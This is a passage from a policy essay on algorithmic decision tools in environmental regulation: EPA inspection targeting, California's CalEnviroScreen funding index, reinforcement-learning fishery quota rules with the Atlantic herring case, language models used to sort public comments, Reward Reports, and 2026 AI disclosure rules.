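| Selected facilities in significant noncompliance | 97% | 87% |
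| Average excess, on the study's combined measure | 116 | 210 |
| Average minority share of the local population | 16.7% | 19% |

The two lists had only about half their facilities in common. Ranking by size of excess moved attention towards denser areas with more minority residents, while local incomes hardly differed. The shift in minority share is modest, and the much larger difference in pollution is a better reason to reconsider the target. Neither model predicted harm to residents, because a percentage over the limit doesn't account for how many people use the river or how polluted it already was.

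Before any modelling, EPA also limited its initiative to facilities with individual permits. This excluded facilities with general permits, which each cover many similar dischargers. The exclusion left out 42% of the country's sewage plants, and ranking the remaining facilities could not correct for it. The choice of permit type often depends on a state's usual practice, and neighbouring Virginia and North Carolina chose differently for similar sewage plants. Minority residents made up 24% of the population around facilities with general permits, compared with 17% around the smaller facilities with individual permits.

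Benami told Stanford University that turning the initiative into code "forced a conversation about making implicit decisions explicit". The researchers had that conversation among themselves, but people living near the excluded plants would have had a stronger interest in it. An agency could start a similar conversation with those residents by showing them both lists and a map of the sites that appear on neither.

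### Records that reflect where people looked

Even with a well-chosen target, past records can mislead a model because they show only what inspectors found at the sites they visited. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) examined a model for scheduling food inspections and found that it treated inspections differently depending on which group of inspectors had carried them out, so its benefits varied by area. An environmental agency could have the same problem if one district had a strict inspector and another a lenient one. Factories in the strict district would have worse records, so the model would send more inspectors there, and they would find more violations.

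Public complaints also have gaps as a source of data. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) cites a national Chinese dataset in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of complaints, and the number of complaints varied with local income and internet access. A model trained to predict complaints would partly learn where people have the time and means to complain. The paper's system uses a language model to compare individual pollution events with the conditions in a facility's permit. It treats complaints as context and does not train on them as proof of a violation, which seems sensible.

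### How California ranks neighbourhoods

Some ranking tools direct money instead of inspectors. CalEnviroScreen, California's index of pollution and vulnerability, ranks census tracts, the small areas used to count the population. The state must spend at least 25% of the available money from its carbon-permit auctions on "disadvantaged communities", which it identifies mainly with this index. According to CalMatters' *California's pollution ranking tool just dropped Bay Area neighborhoods—and their funding* (2026), these communities have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015.

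The index uses a formula that people wrote by hand, but it raises the same questions about targets, data and cut-offs as a learned decision tool. According to Source Cooperative, which hosts a copy of the data, the latest version combines 14 indicators into a pollution score and nine into a population vulnerability score, each from 0 to 10, and multiplies the two. A tract that scores 8 for pollution and 3 for vulnerability gets 24, so it ranks below one that scores 5 on both and gets 25. Someone who thinks dirty air deserves attention regardless of who breathes it would reject that order.

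In *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimated that qualifying under an earlier version of the tool roughly doubled a tract's funding. The total effect was $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million for each of the 2,007 tracts in the estimate.

The preprint *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023) tested version 4.0 by changing the health measures, how indicators were put on a common scale and how they were combined. Under these plausible changes, 16.1% of all tracts could gain or lose their qualifying status. Switching from percentile ranks to another standard scale alone changed the status of 5.3%. Percentiles show only a tract's rank, so two tracts near the top for diesel pollution get almost the same score even if one has three times as much as the other.

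The results were least stable at the cut-off, where they mattered most. A tract there could move by 44 percentile ranks between models, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. The index is therefore much better at identifying the worst-off places than at separating those just above the cut-off from those just below it.

Changing the index to help one group can also take funding from another. Pollution can contribute to cancer and kidney disease, but adding either to the health indicators would reduce the influence of low birthweight, which affects Black infants disproportionately, and some tracts with large Black populations would no longer qualify for funding. The index measures respiratory health by emergency visits for asthma, which can miss immigrants who use emergency rooms less. Replacing these visits with survey data on chronic lung disease would help tracts where at least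 30% of residents were born abroad.

Huynh and colleagues also searched for models that favoured one political party and found they could tilt the results towards it by up to 39%. They don't suggest that anyone has done this. Their main remedy is to let a tract qualify under any of several reasonable models. California had already done a version of this in 2022 by keeping areas that qualified under the previous model, which reduced the instability by 40.7%. Adding the researchers' alternative as a third model would have brought the reduction to 71%, but more places would then share the same money.

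### What public comments changed

California has revised both the index and the list of qualifying places in response to input from outsiders. In 2022, after tribal representatives pointed out that missing data had in effect shut tribes out of funding, the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) added all land under the control of federally recognised tribes. For version 5.0, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which develops the index, went further and worked with eight community organisations before publishing a draft. Together they proposed two new indicators, diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution such as petrol stations. The collaboration fell short of partnership on Arnstein's ladder because OEHHA kept the final decision.

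The draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0 came out in January 2026 and drew more than 100 comments. OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) explains how the agency handled them.

| Request | OEHHA's response |
|---|---|
| Check the data for Hunters Point, a polluted former shipyard area in San Francisco | Restored diesel sources left out by mistake and a hazardous-waste site with a wrong address |
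| Explain sudden changes in scores | Added a warning on the map for tracts whose scores had changed sharply |
| Distinguish active oil and gas wells from idle ones | Changed the map |
| Change how the index weights its indicators | Declined for version 5.0 |
| Add climate risks such as heat and flooding | Promised an evaluation from 2027 |
| Use air measurements collected by residents | Kept the state's existing data, with further talks |

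The comments did not change the structure of the index, but they led to valuable corrections because residents caught factual errors that the agency had missed.

Hunters Point also shows why accurate data may not settle an argument. The tract's population had doubled since version 4.0, and OEHHA thinks its vulnerability score fell because wealthier people moved into new housing. The agency accepts that this doesn't mean life has improved for longer-term residents. A tract average combines them with their new neighbours.

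OEHHA's requirements for new indicators exclude some local knowledge. An indicator must have data for every tract in the state and reflect a statewide concern. Huynh told CalMatters that San Francisco has data on indoor air quality but the state as a whole does not, so the index leaves it out. OEHHA also rejected one source of diabetes data because it could not publish the raw values, which would have made the results harder for outsiders to reproduce. Transparency can therefore rule out data that might describe some places better.

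People on several sides were dissatisfied with the process. Local News Matters' *Bay Area groups push back on California map that determines disadvantaged communities* (2026) reports that more than 100 local groups objected to the draft. The final version then removed six San Francisco tracts that the draft had placed in the top 25%. OEHHA says its corrections changed Bay Area scores only slightly, but a slight change can move a tract near the cutoff out of the top 25%, and a tract can also fall in a relative ranking because others rise. The California Council for Environmental and Economic Balance (CCEEB), on the other hand, complained that working only with community groups had produced indicators that "may be unwarranted".

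CalEPA sets the cut-off separately. Its *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026) defends the 25% cut-off by citing rates of hardship in California, which range from 15.3% of adults without a high school diploma to 34.8% of people in or near poverty. Rates that far apart could support almost any cut-off between them. The agency's better argument is that a wider definition would spread the money too thinly.

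Although the cutoff is 25%, the proposal covers 2,704 tracts, or about 30% of the state's total, before counting tribal land. These include the 2,259 tracts with the highest overall scores, nine very polluted tracts with too little population data for a score, and 436 that overlap with areas that qualified under version 4.0. Brightline Defense, a San Francisco advocacy group, wants to include the top 35%, along with areas that qualified under version 3.0 and those within half a mile of a top-ranked tract. CalEPA stopped taking comments on August 14, and the designation was still preliminary at the start of September.

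### Publishing the rule without helping firms avoid inspection

Huynh and colleagues could test rival versions of CalEnviroScreen because California publishes the tool's data and method. This openness carries little risk, since residents can't easily fake their neighbourhood's asthma rate to win a grant. Disclosing how a regulator scores factories is riskier. Hino and colleagues warned that firms might manipulate the data they report, or relax their standards once they knew they were unlikely to be inspected.

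Under the Clean Water Act, facilities measure and report their own discharges. Benami and colleagues found that 10,110 of 37,804 facilities with general permits were in significant noncompliance for failing to submit reports. If a model looked only for discharges over the limit, a firm could hide them by reporting nothing. Missing reports should therefore raise a facility's score.

The Stanford researchers' remedy for complacency is to inspect some facilities at random, but a small number of random inspections may not deter cheating. In a hypothetical case, a regulator can inspect 100 of 1,000 factories and publishes every score. If it inspects the top 100, the other 900 know they won't be inspected. If it inspects the top 80 and draws 20 at random from the remaining 920, each of those 920 has about a 2.2% chance of inspection. With a penalty of $200,000, the expected cost of cheating is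 about $4,300, so a firm that could save $20,000 by switching off its water treatment would still gain by doing so. The penalty would have to exceed $920,000 to deter it.

A few random inspections are therefore a weak deterrent unless penalties are high. They are still useful because they show what happens at sites the model would not have selected, and analysts can use the results to correct the bias in past records.

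The regulator can also be selective about what it publishes. Residents need to know what the tool predicts, which facilities it covers, where the cut-off falls and how inspections are spread across neighbourhoods. The regulator can publish all of this and still have good reason to withhold the current scores until the inspections are over, because a firm could use them to learn that it is safe from inspection this year. Some inputs are also harder to manipulate than others. A firm can misreport its discharges more easily than it can alter water samples that the regulator takes downstream. It can't change the age of its plant without rebuilding, but a score that relied heavily on age would give a careful owner of an old plant no way to reduce inspections.

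## Keeping the problem solvable as more people and values are included

California could add diabetes to CalEnviroScreen with almost no extra computation, because the index only ranks places by their current conditions. A tool that plans ahead needs an action for every situation that might arise, and each extra variable multiplies the number of situations.

### How the number of states grows

Suppose the imaginary fishery's tool records each variable at ten levels. With three variables (the fish stock, the sea temperature and the price of fish), it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 states. If the panel adds terns, seals and eelgrass, it has a million. Dynamic programming uses the probability of moving from each state to every other state under each action. With ten possible quotas, the three-variable model could need 10 million of these probabilities and the six-variable model 10 trillion. Most would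 be zero, since a nearly depleted fish stock can't fully recover in a year, but the number that aren't zero would still grow steeply. Recording twenty levels instead of ten would turn the million states into 64 million.

Competing models of nature also add states if the tool plans for future learning, because it must track the weight given to each model. Four models add three variables, since the fourth weight follows from the other three. If each weight moves in steps of one ninth, there are 220 possible sets of weights, so 1,000 states become 220,000. This helps explain why an early proposal for Delaware Bay, described by Chapman and colleagues, covered several species but only two competing models.

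Some new values add no states. A reward for living fish, for example, uses the stock, which the tool already tracks. Other additions need little extra computation. If the quota depends only on the fish, and terns eat too few of them to affect the stock, analysts can simulate the fish first and calculate the terns afterwards. Each new predator then adds one calculation instead of multiplying the size of the problem by ten.

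### More objectives, more questions

Adding objectives also increases the number of possible trade-offs. The second column of the table counts the ways to divide 100% of the weight among the objectives in steps of 10%. The third is based on each person answering three questions about the curve for each objective, then comparing the objectives' swings. The last applies if the value of one objective can depend on any combination of the others.

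| Objectives | Possible sets of weights | Questions per person, if scores simply add up | Weights per person, if every combination can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 23 | 62 |
| 14 | 1,144,066 | 55 | 16,382 |

A computer can work through a million sets of weights for a simple model, but participants have much less capacity to answer questions. With 14 objectives and five minutes a question, even the simplest case would take each participant more than four and a half hours. Covering every combination of objectives would take 16,382 questions, which nobody could answer. Analysts therefore assume that most combinations don't matter. They should tell participants about this assumption because it may be wrong. For example, a crew might value a high quota much less in a year when fuel is expensive.

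### Four limits

When officials reject a proposal, they often say the model can't handle it. The obstacle may be a lack of computing power, data or participants' time, or it may be a legal deadline, and each needs a different remedy. A faster computer can search more policies, but it can't replace missing records of seal births. More meetings may produce a better model, but they exclude crew members who can't take another day off. Extending a deadline gives analysts time to collect data while leaving last year's quota in force.

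An agency should therefore explain which limit led it to reject a proposal. If it says it has no data on shore fishing, for example, families who fish from the shore can offer to keep a log.

### Which values pass the usual test

Agencies commonly ask whether a new term is measurable, predictable and within the regulator's remit, as the advisers did when they rejected additions to the reward in Delaware Bay. In the imaginary fishery, terns would meet these requirements if wardens counted nests every year, a model linked the number of nests to the fish stock, and the law let a fishery regulator consider birds. The requirements are reasonable for a term in a reward function because a tool can only optimize quantities it can calculate.

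The test still favours whatever governments and industries have already paid to count. Fish landings have long records because taxes and quotas depend on them, while a family's catch from the shore may have none. The test is least favourable to cultural and spiritual values. A community that considers a fishing ground sacred may refuse to score it, because a score implies that enough tonnes of fish could make up for its loss.

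A value that fails the test can still limit which actions the tool considers. The regulator can forbid fishing on the sacred ground, for example, which makes the problem smaller because the tool has fewer actions to compare. Analysts can then report how much the rule reduces the catch without putting a price on the ground.

Including cultural values doesn't have to slow the work down much either. In 2010 the US Geological Survey ran a project on controlling non-native trout below Glen Canyon Dam. Some tribes objected to killing fish near where the Colorado and Little Colorado rivers meet, a place they hold sacred. The agencies and tribes stated and weighed their own objectives at two workshops within a month. The options that ranked highest for all of them removed trout mainly from a stretch farther upstream, with variations that respected cultural values.

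### The Atlantic herring workshops

All four limits affected a decision about Atlantic herring off the north-eastern United States. Fishing boats landed an average of 85,000 tonnes a year between 2008 and 2017, much of it for lobster bait. Tuna, seabirds and whales also eat herring, and the people who fish for tuna or take tourists to see whales have long complained that the herring fleet takes too much.

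The New England Fishery Management Council recommends the rules for this fishery to the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS). In January 2016, the Council asked for a management strategy evaluation, which compares harvest rules by simulating them. It wanted a rule that accounted for predators, and it wanted the results within a year.

Feeney, Boelke and colleagues explain in *Integrating management strategy evaluation into fisheries management* that the Council let anyone attend its workshops because hundreds of people had an interest in herring and a hand-picked group would have aroused suspicion. The first workshop, in May 2016, drew 64 people, including herring, lobster and tuna fishers, whale-watching businesses, conservation groups and scientists. The second, in December, drew 65, but only about half had attended the first, so the organisers had to spend time repeating the basics.

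Open invitations also brought in people the organisers would not have thought to ask. Scientists from another federal agency supplied data the team lacked on how terns breed and what they feed their chicks.

Other conversations went badly at first. When analysts asked how often a closure would be acceptable, herring fishers said they could tolerate many, because they thought a closure meant a season ending early when the quota ran out. The analysts meant a whole year without fishing. Some participants also treated the workshop as a negotiation and exaggerated what they wanted, until they understood that the analysts were looking for rules to meet their stated preferences.

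The Council approved 14 performance measures from the first workshop. The analysts calculated all of them, including some they expected to be uninformative, because they wanted the public to see the results.

### What the analysts could model in a year

In *The dream and the reality*, Deroba, Gaichas and colleagues tested 5,460 rules, most of which had the same form. The fleet may fish at a chosen maximum rate when the stock is above one size, and must stop when it is below a smaller size. Between the two sizes, the allowed rate falls in a straight line as the stock shrinks. They tried 1,360 versions of this rule under each of four timetables for changing the quota. The other 20 rules were based on constant catches.

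They tested each rule in eight simulated environments, which combined high or low productivity, fast or slow growth, and stock surveys that were either right on average or 60% too high. They ran each rule 100 times in each environment, for 150 years per run, which came to 655 million simulated years. Adding another uncertainty with two settings would have doubled that total.

The analysts still finished on time, and the main omissions had other causes.

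| Left out | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Population models of whales, seals and porpoises | Data: no records from which to estimate how breeding depends on numbers |
| Herring shortages lasting days or weeks in a small area | Data: most records were too coarse, and the model covered the whole stock a year at a time |
| Incomes from tuna fishing and whale watching | Deadline: no time for the surveys and economic models |
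| Errors in the estimated target stock | Participants' time: the process already overwhelmed many of them |
| A full stock assessment inside each simulation | Deadline and computing: new code and many more runs |

Some participants had come to discuss local shortages, and several left partway through the first workshop when they realised the model would not cover these shortages. The Council was considering area closures separately. It later recommended a ban on midwater trawling near the coast, which a federal court struck down in 2022.

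The predators the analysts did model mattered less than many people expected. Results for dogfish, a small shark, hardly changed with the rule. Tuna weight depended on how fast herring grew, which no quota can control. Only terns fared noticeably worse under some rules, and the evidence linking them to herring was thin. Deroba and colleagues used a trend that was not statistically significant to set the level of herring below which tern breeding would suffer, about 400,000 tonnes.

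The Council then discarded constant catches and a rule that limited changes in the quota to 15%, because these options gave up too much catch or harmed the terns too often. The second workshop ran out of time to narrow the remaining rules, and deadlines left no time for a third. Managers and their advisers therefore cut thousands of rules to ten at ordinary public meetings. As a result, the workshop participants had much less say in the shortlist than in the objectives.

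### The rule and the stock since 2018

In September 2018 the Council chose a slight variation on one of the ten rules. It lets the fleet fish at up to 80% of the rate that would give the largest sustainable catch, as long as the spawning stock is at least half its target. Below that level, the permitted rate falls steadily, reaching zero when the stock is at 10% of its target. The rule took effect in 2021.

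The herring stock was already in trouble when the Council voted. ASMFC's *Atlantic Herring* reports that the 2018 assessment found the lowest numbers of young fish on record. According to NMFS's *2025–2027 Atlantic Herring Fishery Specifications* (2025), the 2024 assessment put the spawning stock at 26% of its target and found no explanation for the shortage of young fish. NMFS cut the 2025 catch limit from a planned 23,961 tonnes to 2,710, then raised it to 4,556 because the fleet had caught only about half of its 2024 limit. The 2026 limit is 9,134 tonnes. The target date for rebuilding the stock has moved from 2026 to 2028 and then to 2031.

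Merrick, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *June 2026 Management Track Peer Review Panel Report*, put the spawning stock at 19% of its target in 2025. This figure comes from a new assessment model, so it doesn't by itself show a further fall since 2024. At 19%, the rule allows fishing at only 18% of the rate for the largest sustainable catch:

0.8 × (19 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.18

Merrick and colleagues found no overfishing and mainly blamed poor survival and a lack of young fish. The rule has therefore cut fishing when herring are scarce, as the Council intended, but that has not been enough to rebuild the stock. The rule remains in use. *Recent PDT Meeting Summaries*, from the Council's technical planning team, outlines options for new catch limits for 2027 to 2031 and for tighter restrictions on carrying over unused catch.

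In hindsight, the most important omission from the simulations was change over time. The eight simulated environments differed from one another, but within each one, growth, natural deaths and the average number of young fish produced by a given spawning stock stayed fixed for 150 years, so no simulation tested the rules against a lasting decline in productivity. Deroba and colleagues named changing biology as a topic for future work. The forecasts still rely on a similar assumption. They use average numbers of young fish since records began and assume that the recent poor survival will end. Merrick and colleagues think the forecasts are probably too optimistic.

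Participants also worried that assessments might overestimate the stock, so four of the eight simulated environments included that error. NMFS reports that the 2024 assessment model did overestimate the stock and needed correcting.

### Simplifying without losing much

One remedy is to merge states. *Solving K-MDPs* (Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which an analyst chooses the number of states, K, and an algorithm searches for the grouping that loses the least value. In this invented example, each number is the long-run reward if the tool takes that action now and the best actions afterwards.

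| Stock (tonnes) | Close the fishery | Small quota | Large quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| 35,000 | 110 | 108 | 85 |
| 55,000 | 125 | 131 | 128 |
| 80,000 | 140 | 150 | 158 |

Closing the fishery is best at both of the smaller stocks, so merging them loses no points. Merging the two larger stocks and setting a large quota for both loses 3 points, or about 2%, whenever the stock is at 55,000 tonnes. The policy then fits in one sentence: close the fishery when the stock is small and set a large quota otherwise. Such losses can add up over the years, so the analyst should also simulate the simplified policy from start to finish.

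This method needs the values in the table, so someone has to solve the full problem first. It makes a policy easier to read but doesn't help when the problem is too large to solve. The groups also depend on the reward. Two stocks with the same best quota may feed very different numbers of terns, so analysts have to regroup the states whenever the panel changes what the reward includes.

A proxy uses something already in the model to represent something that is missing from it. Nearly every group at the herring workshops wanted a measure of the herring stock, and Deroba and colleagues suggest that this measure could also represent whale watching and other uses they had not modelled. But proxies can be weak. In the tern data, the total weight of herring was related to what chicks ate at six of 13 colonies but to breeding success at only one, so a regulator who wants to protect terns should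 count the terns themselves.

Simple policies often perform well. The herring rule has three adjustable numbers, and a rule of that size matched neural networks on total catch in the walleye study. Deroba and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the herring quota only every three or five years, which gives the fleet more certainty. The share of years with good tern breeding fell from more than 90% to more than 80% at similar catches. Because the analysts reported these figures instead of just calling the effect small, the Council could weigh that loss against the benefit of a steadier quota.

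Another approach is to adopt a basic model now and add the rest later. This suits a legal deadline, but the later stage may lack money or staff. A 2025 review of the herring assessment made a dozen research recommendations. By June 2026 there had been little progress on them, partly because little time had passed and partly because resources were short. A promise to add whales or local shortages in the next version should therefore come with a date and a budget.

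Deep reinforcement learning, which stores the policy in a neural network, handles the growth in states best. A small network with six inputs and two layers of 64 units has 4,673 adjustable numbers, and doubling the inputs to twelve raises that to only 5,057. A table with ten levels per variable would grow from a million rows to a trillion. Training will still take longer with twelve variables, and the simulated environment still has to represent all of them, so missing data remain a problem.

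However, none of those 5,057 numbers can be interpreted on its own. As with the walleye networks, someone has to plot the policy's outputs to inspect it, and twelve inputs make 66 pairs of variables. Chapman and colleagues describe a further difficulty with learning directly from historical records, which is how to judge a policy that nobody has tried, such as a first closure of the spawning grounds.

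### Language models as readers and stand-ins

Software can reduce the time participants and staff spend reading comments. The British government reported in 2025 that its tool Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Language models are probably accurate enough on common themes for this work, judging by how well they coded the humanitarian interviews.

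Rare objections are harder to identify. Suppose ten of 2,000 comments on the fishery come from families who fish from the shore for food. A program that recognises nine of the ten, and wrongly adds 1% of the other comments, will file about 29 comments under their objection, 20 of them wrongly. An official who checks 100 comments at random has only a 40% chance of seeing any from the families.

During the 2018 comment period on the herring rule, only about 15 comments, or 3%, discussed the simulations, yet those were the most relevant to the modellers. Agencies should therefore set up the software to list unusual objections separately, in their original words, and have a person read all of them.

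Summaries can also lose the details that make a comment useful. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that summaries by language models were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad conclusions. The study used scientific papers and models that are now old, so the figure may not hold for public comments summarized by current models. But the same error would reduce "eelgrass died north of the harbour after trawling in May" to "concern about habitat", which is too vague for a modeller to use.

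Using a language model to speak for absent people is much riskier. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people. When told to answer as a member of a group, the models tended to sound like outsiders describing it, and their answers varied less than those of real members.

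Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave language models extensive data about individual Americans, then compared the models' answers with those people's own in 19 studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2. The simulated answers were more accurate for people who were educated, well paid or politically moderate. Regulators are most likely to want simulated answers for people who rarely come to meetings, such as low-paid deckhands, but the method seems to work worst for them.

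Results improve when the model has first interviewed the person. Park and colleagues (2024) built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But a regulator who can reach someone for a two-hour interview could also ask them about the quota directly. Newer models will probably imitate people better, but their answers can't reflect a family's dependence on one particular beach unless someone has recorded it. Simulated stakeholders are useful for testing whether a questionnaire makes sense or for suggesting objections before a meeting, but their answers should not set weights in the reward.

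### Whether inclusion makes the problem harder

Participants can also make a model smaller. If the crews know that sea temperature barely affects their fish, analysts can remove it from the model, which cuts the number of states by 90%. They can check the crews' advice by varying the temperature in the simulation and seeing whether the best quota changes.

However, which variables matter depends on whose values count. If the fishery's reward is the value of the catch, with a constant price and no costs, the crews can safely leave the price out, because doubling it doubles the score of every policy and doesn't change the best quota. Once the reward also includes the birdwatchers' value for living fish, the price matters. At the original price, a weight of 0.1 on living fish leads to a steady stock of 62,500 tonnes. If the price doubles, the same value for living fish has a weight of only 0.05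 relative to the catch, and the best stock falls to 56,250 tonnes.

The herring case supports both sides. Open workshops lengthened the list of objectives, used up time on introductions and left thousands of rules to sort. They also produced the tern data, and testing the public's measures showed that those for dogfish and tuna could not help managers choose between rules. The analysts suspected that some measures would be uninformative, but dropping them before the tests would have looked like ignoring the people who proposed them. Goethel, Lucey and colleagues argue in *Closing the feedback loop* that involving stakeholders can remove obstacles that opaque decisions create later.

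Including more people and values therefore does make the problem harder to solve, but computing is less of an obstacle than the number of states suggests. The herring team could simulate 655 million years of fishing but could not fit in a third workshop. A regulator who can afford either a larger computer or another round of meetings would usually do better to choose the meetings, and to begin them before the legal time limit starts to run.

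## Publishing, checking and revising the tool

People who have spent a year negotiating a reward function need a way to check that the regulator is using it. Suppose the fishery's panel gives each tonne left in the sea a weight of 0.1, with no discounting, so the tool aims for a stock of 62,500 tonnes. This year's survey finds 60,000 tonnes, which would grow to 69,600 without fishing, so the quota should be 7,100 tonnes, but the regulator announces 13,350. Anyone with the formula can see that this quota doesn't match the agreed reward. Anyone who also has the version history can find that the regulator ran last year's reward, in which the weight was 0.05 and the target stock was 56,250 tonnes.

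### What an outsider needs

| What to publish | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Objectives and weights, with who chose each and how | Challenge a weight that an analyst chose alone |
| The simulated environment and its assumptions | Add the harm from spring trawling and see whether the best policy changes |
| Data, or supervised access to sensitive data | Find a missing survey or a wrong location |
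| Code, settings and the trained policy | Repeat the calculation |
| Version history | Match a recommendation to the reward behind it |
| Test results, including those of simpler rules | Judge whether the tool is worth its complexity |
| Known failures | Check that an old fault has not returned |
| Objections, with the regulator's answers | Reopen an objection that later evidence supports |

The trained policy belongs on the list because training involves chance, so two runs of the same code can produce different policies. A regulator should publish everything on the list before comments open. People could read about the Delaware Bay model during the comment period but could not run it.

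Different people need different parts of this material. A crew member who doubts that the weights are fair needs a record of the process, including the panel's members, answers and votes. A scientist who thinks the growth rate is too high needs the code and the simulated environment to change the rate and rerun the model. A processor whose supply has shrunk wants to know why the quota fell this year. The regulator can answer by publishing the inputs and the quotas that other inputs would have produced. At 60,000 tonnes the quota is 7,100, at 55,000 it would have been 2,400, and at 50,000 the fishery would have closed.

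Published code alone doesn't explain a learned policy, because the training program is often a standard package that could be used for a dam or a fishery, and the numbers it produces mean little on their own. Tools that keep learning in use are even harder to understand. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, point out that the policy, the stored data and the surroundings all affect one another, so the cause of a failure is hard to trace. The regulator should therefore also show how the policy behaves, for example by publishing curves of quota against stock and simulated histories that include bad years.

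### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document for recording what a system optimises and how that changes. Better-known formats, such as Model Cards, summarise a model's intended uses and test results at one moment. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a new Model Card after every update would leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would prove them wrong.

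Their argument rests on feedback, which a quota tool would have in several forms. The tool responds to each new survey. If analysts retrain it on recent landings, it learns from data that its own quotas helped to produce. The quotas can also change the fishery. For example, a run of steady quotas might persuade crews to borrow money for bigger boats, and a closure would then hurt them more than it did when they stated their values. The unchanged reward function would no longer describe what they want.

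A Reward Report has six sections. The specimen below fills in the main fields for the fishery tool, with invented entries.

| Section | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Operator, dates, contact | Fishery agency; reward in force 2026–2028; named officer |
| Optimisation intent | Goal, and why a learned policy | Good catches and enough fish for terns; a three-number rule scored 4% lower |
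| | Performance metrics | Tonnes caught, weight 1; tonnes left in the sea, weight 0.1, the median of five panel members' answers |
| | Oversight metrics, watched but not rewarded | Tern chicks per nest; number of closed years |
| | Known failure modes | An early version delayed fishing until after the April survey; the season's dates are now fixed |
| Institutional interface | Roles the tool takes over | First draft of the quota; the director still decides |
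| | Stakeholders | Crews, processors and birdwatchers have seats; families who fish from the shore do not yet |
| | Explainability | Yearly chart of quota against stock |
| | Recourse | Written objections within 30 days; the director replies |
| | Computing used | One graphics processor for two hours |
| Implementation | Reward | Catch + 0.1 × stock, no discounting |
| | Environment | State: stock. Action: quota. Left out: seasons, spawning grounds, prices |
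| | Measurement | April survey, typical error 4,000 tonnes |
| | Algorithm and data flow | Neural network, retrained each May on survey and landing records |
| | Limitations and engineering tricks | Training included a small penalty for closures, which the final scoring leaves out |
| Evaluation | Tests and their validity | 1,000 simulated futures; none had a lasting fall in growth |
| | Performance standard | Stock below 50,000 tonnes in no more than one year in 20 |
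| System maintenance | Reporting cadence | Yearly update, full review every third year |
| | Update triggers | Large forecast errors; repeated overrides; a request from any group on the panel |
| | Changelog | 2026: weight on living fish raised from 0.05 to 0.1; both crew members objected |

The entries most useful to outsiders are the ones an agency would least like to write, such as those on the missing families and the missing test of falling growth. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between their format and others, because each new report has to include what changed since the last one and why.

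The template has no separate field for dissent or for decisions that went against the tool, so a regulator should add both. Designers write the report, so a panel should be able to attach corrections. The worked examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and simulated traffic. They show that people can fill in the template, but not that it improves a regulator's decisions.

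### What disclosure rules require in 2026

Government rules on disclosing AI ask for much less.

| Rules | What they cover | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| United States: OMB Memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies' AI, with extra duties for "high-impact" uses | A yearly inventory and summaries of waivers |
| European Union: AI Act | Extra duties for uses on a "high-risk" list | A database entry for most listed uses |
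| United Kingdom: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with the public directly | A record of the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them | The results of the impact assessment and, above the lowest risk level, a peer review or a summary of it |

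Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the American memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a tool, an agency must complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The memorandum does not require the agency to publish any of this.

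The inventory reveals little about how a tool works. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks for plain-language descriptions of each tool's purpose, outputs and data. For deployed high-impact tools, agencies must also describe the potential impacts, but they answer multiple-choice questions on whether they have completed an impact assessment, had it reviewed and set up an appeal process. The inventory has no field for the reward function, the weights or the error rate. Agencies may withhold details that freedom of information law exempts from disclosure, though OMB forbids withholding them just to avoid embarrassment.

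EPA released its 2025 inventory on February 10, 2026, about two weeks after OMB's deadline. The National Law Review counts 82 numbered entries, some of them not public. Besides the model that ranks hazardous-waste sites, they include:

| Tool | Stage | EPA's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Checks documents, photos, videos and leases for breaches of lead-paint rules | Before deployment | High-impact |
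| Searches surveillance video for criminal investigators | Pilot | Presumed high-impact, but not classed as such |
| Extracts data from pesticide registration documents | Before deployment | Not high-impact |
| Ranks scientific papers for reviews of national air quality standards | Deployed | Not high-impact |

The last classification is debatable. If the program ranks an important study too low, reviewers might overlook it when setting a national standard.

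The inventory also gives an incomplete picture of the uses that may come next. E&E News' *EPA use of artificial intelligence skyrockets* (2025) reports that an internal EPA list had 103 uses, compared with 17 reported in December 2024, but some of the 103 were ideas that nobody had built.

The EU's list of high-risk areas for AI includes policing, migration, education, employment and access to public benefits, but not environmental regulation. A tool that sets fishing quotas or ranks factories for inspection would therefore usually be exempt from the extra duties on high-risk tools. A tool that served as a safety component in a water supply could be covered. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

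An older European law, the 2003 directive on public access to environmental information, may help more. It lets anyone request information that authorities hold about measures affecting the environment, including economic analyses and the assumptions behind them. An authority can refuse on several grounds, such as commercial confidentiality, but it must weigh the public interest in disclosure.

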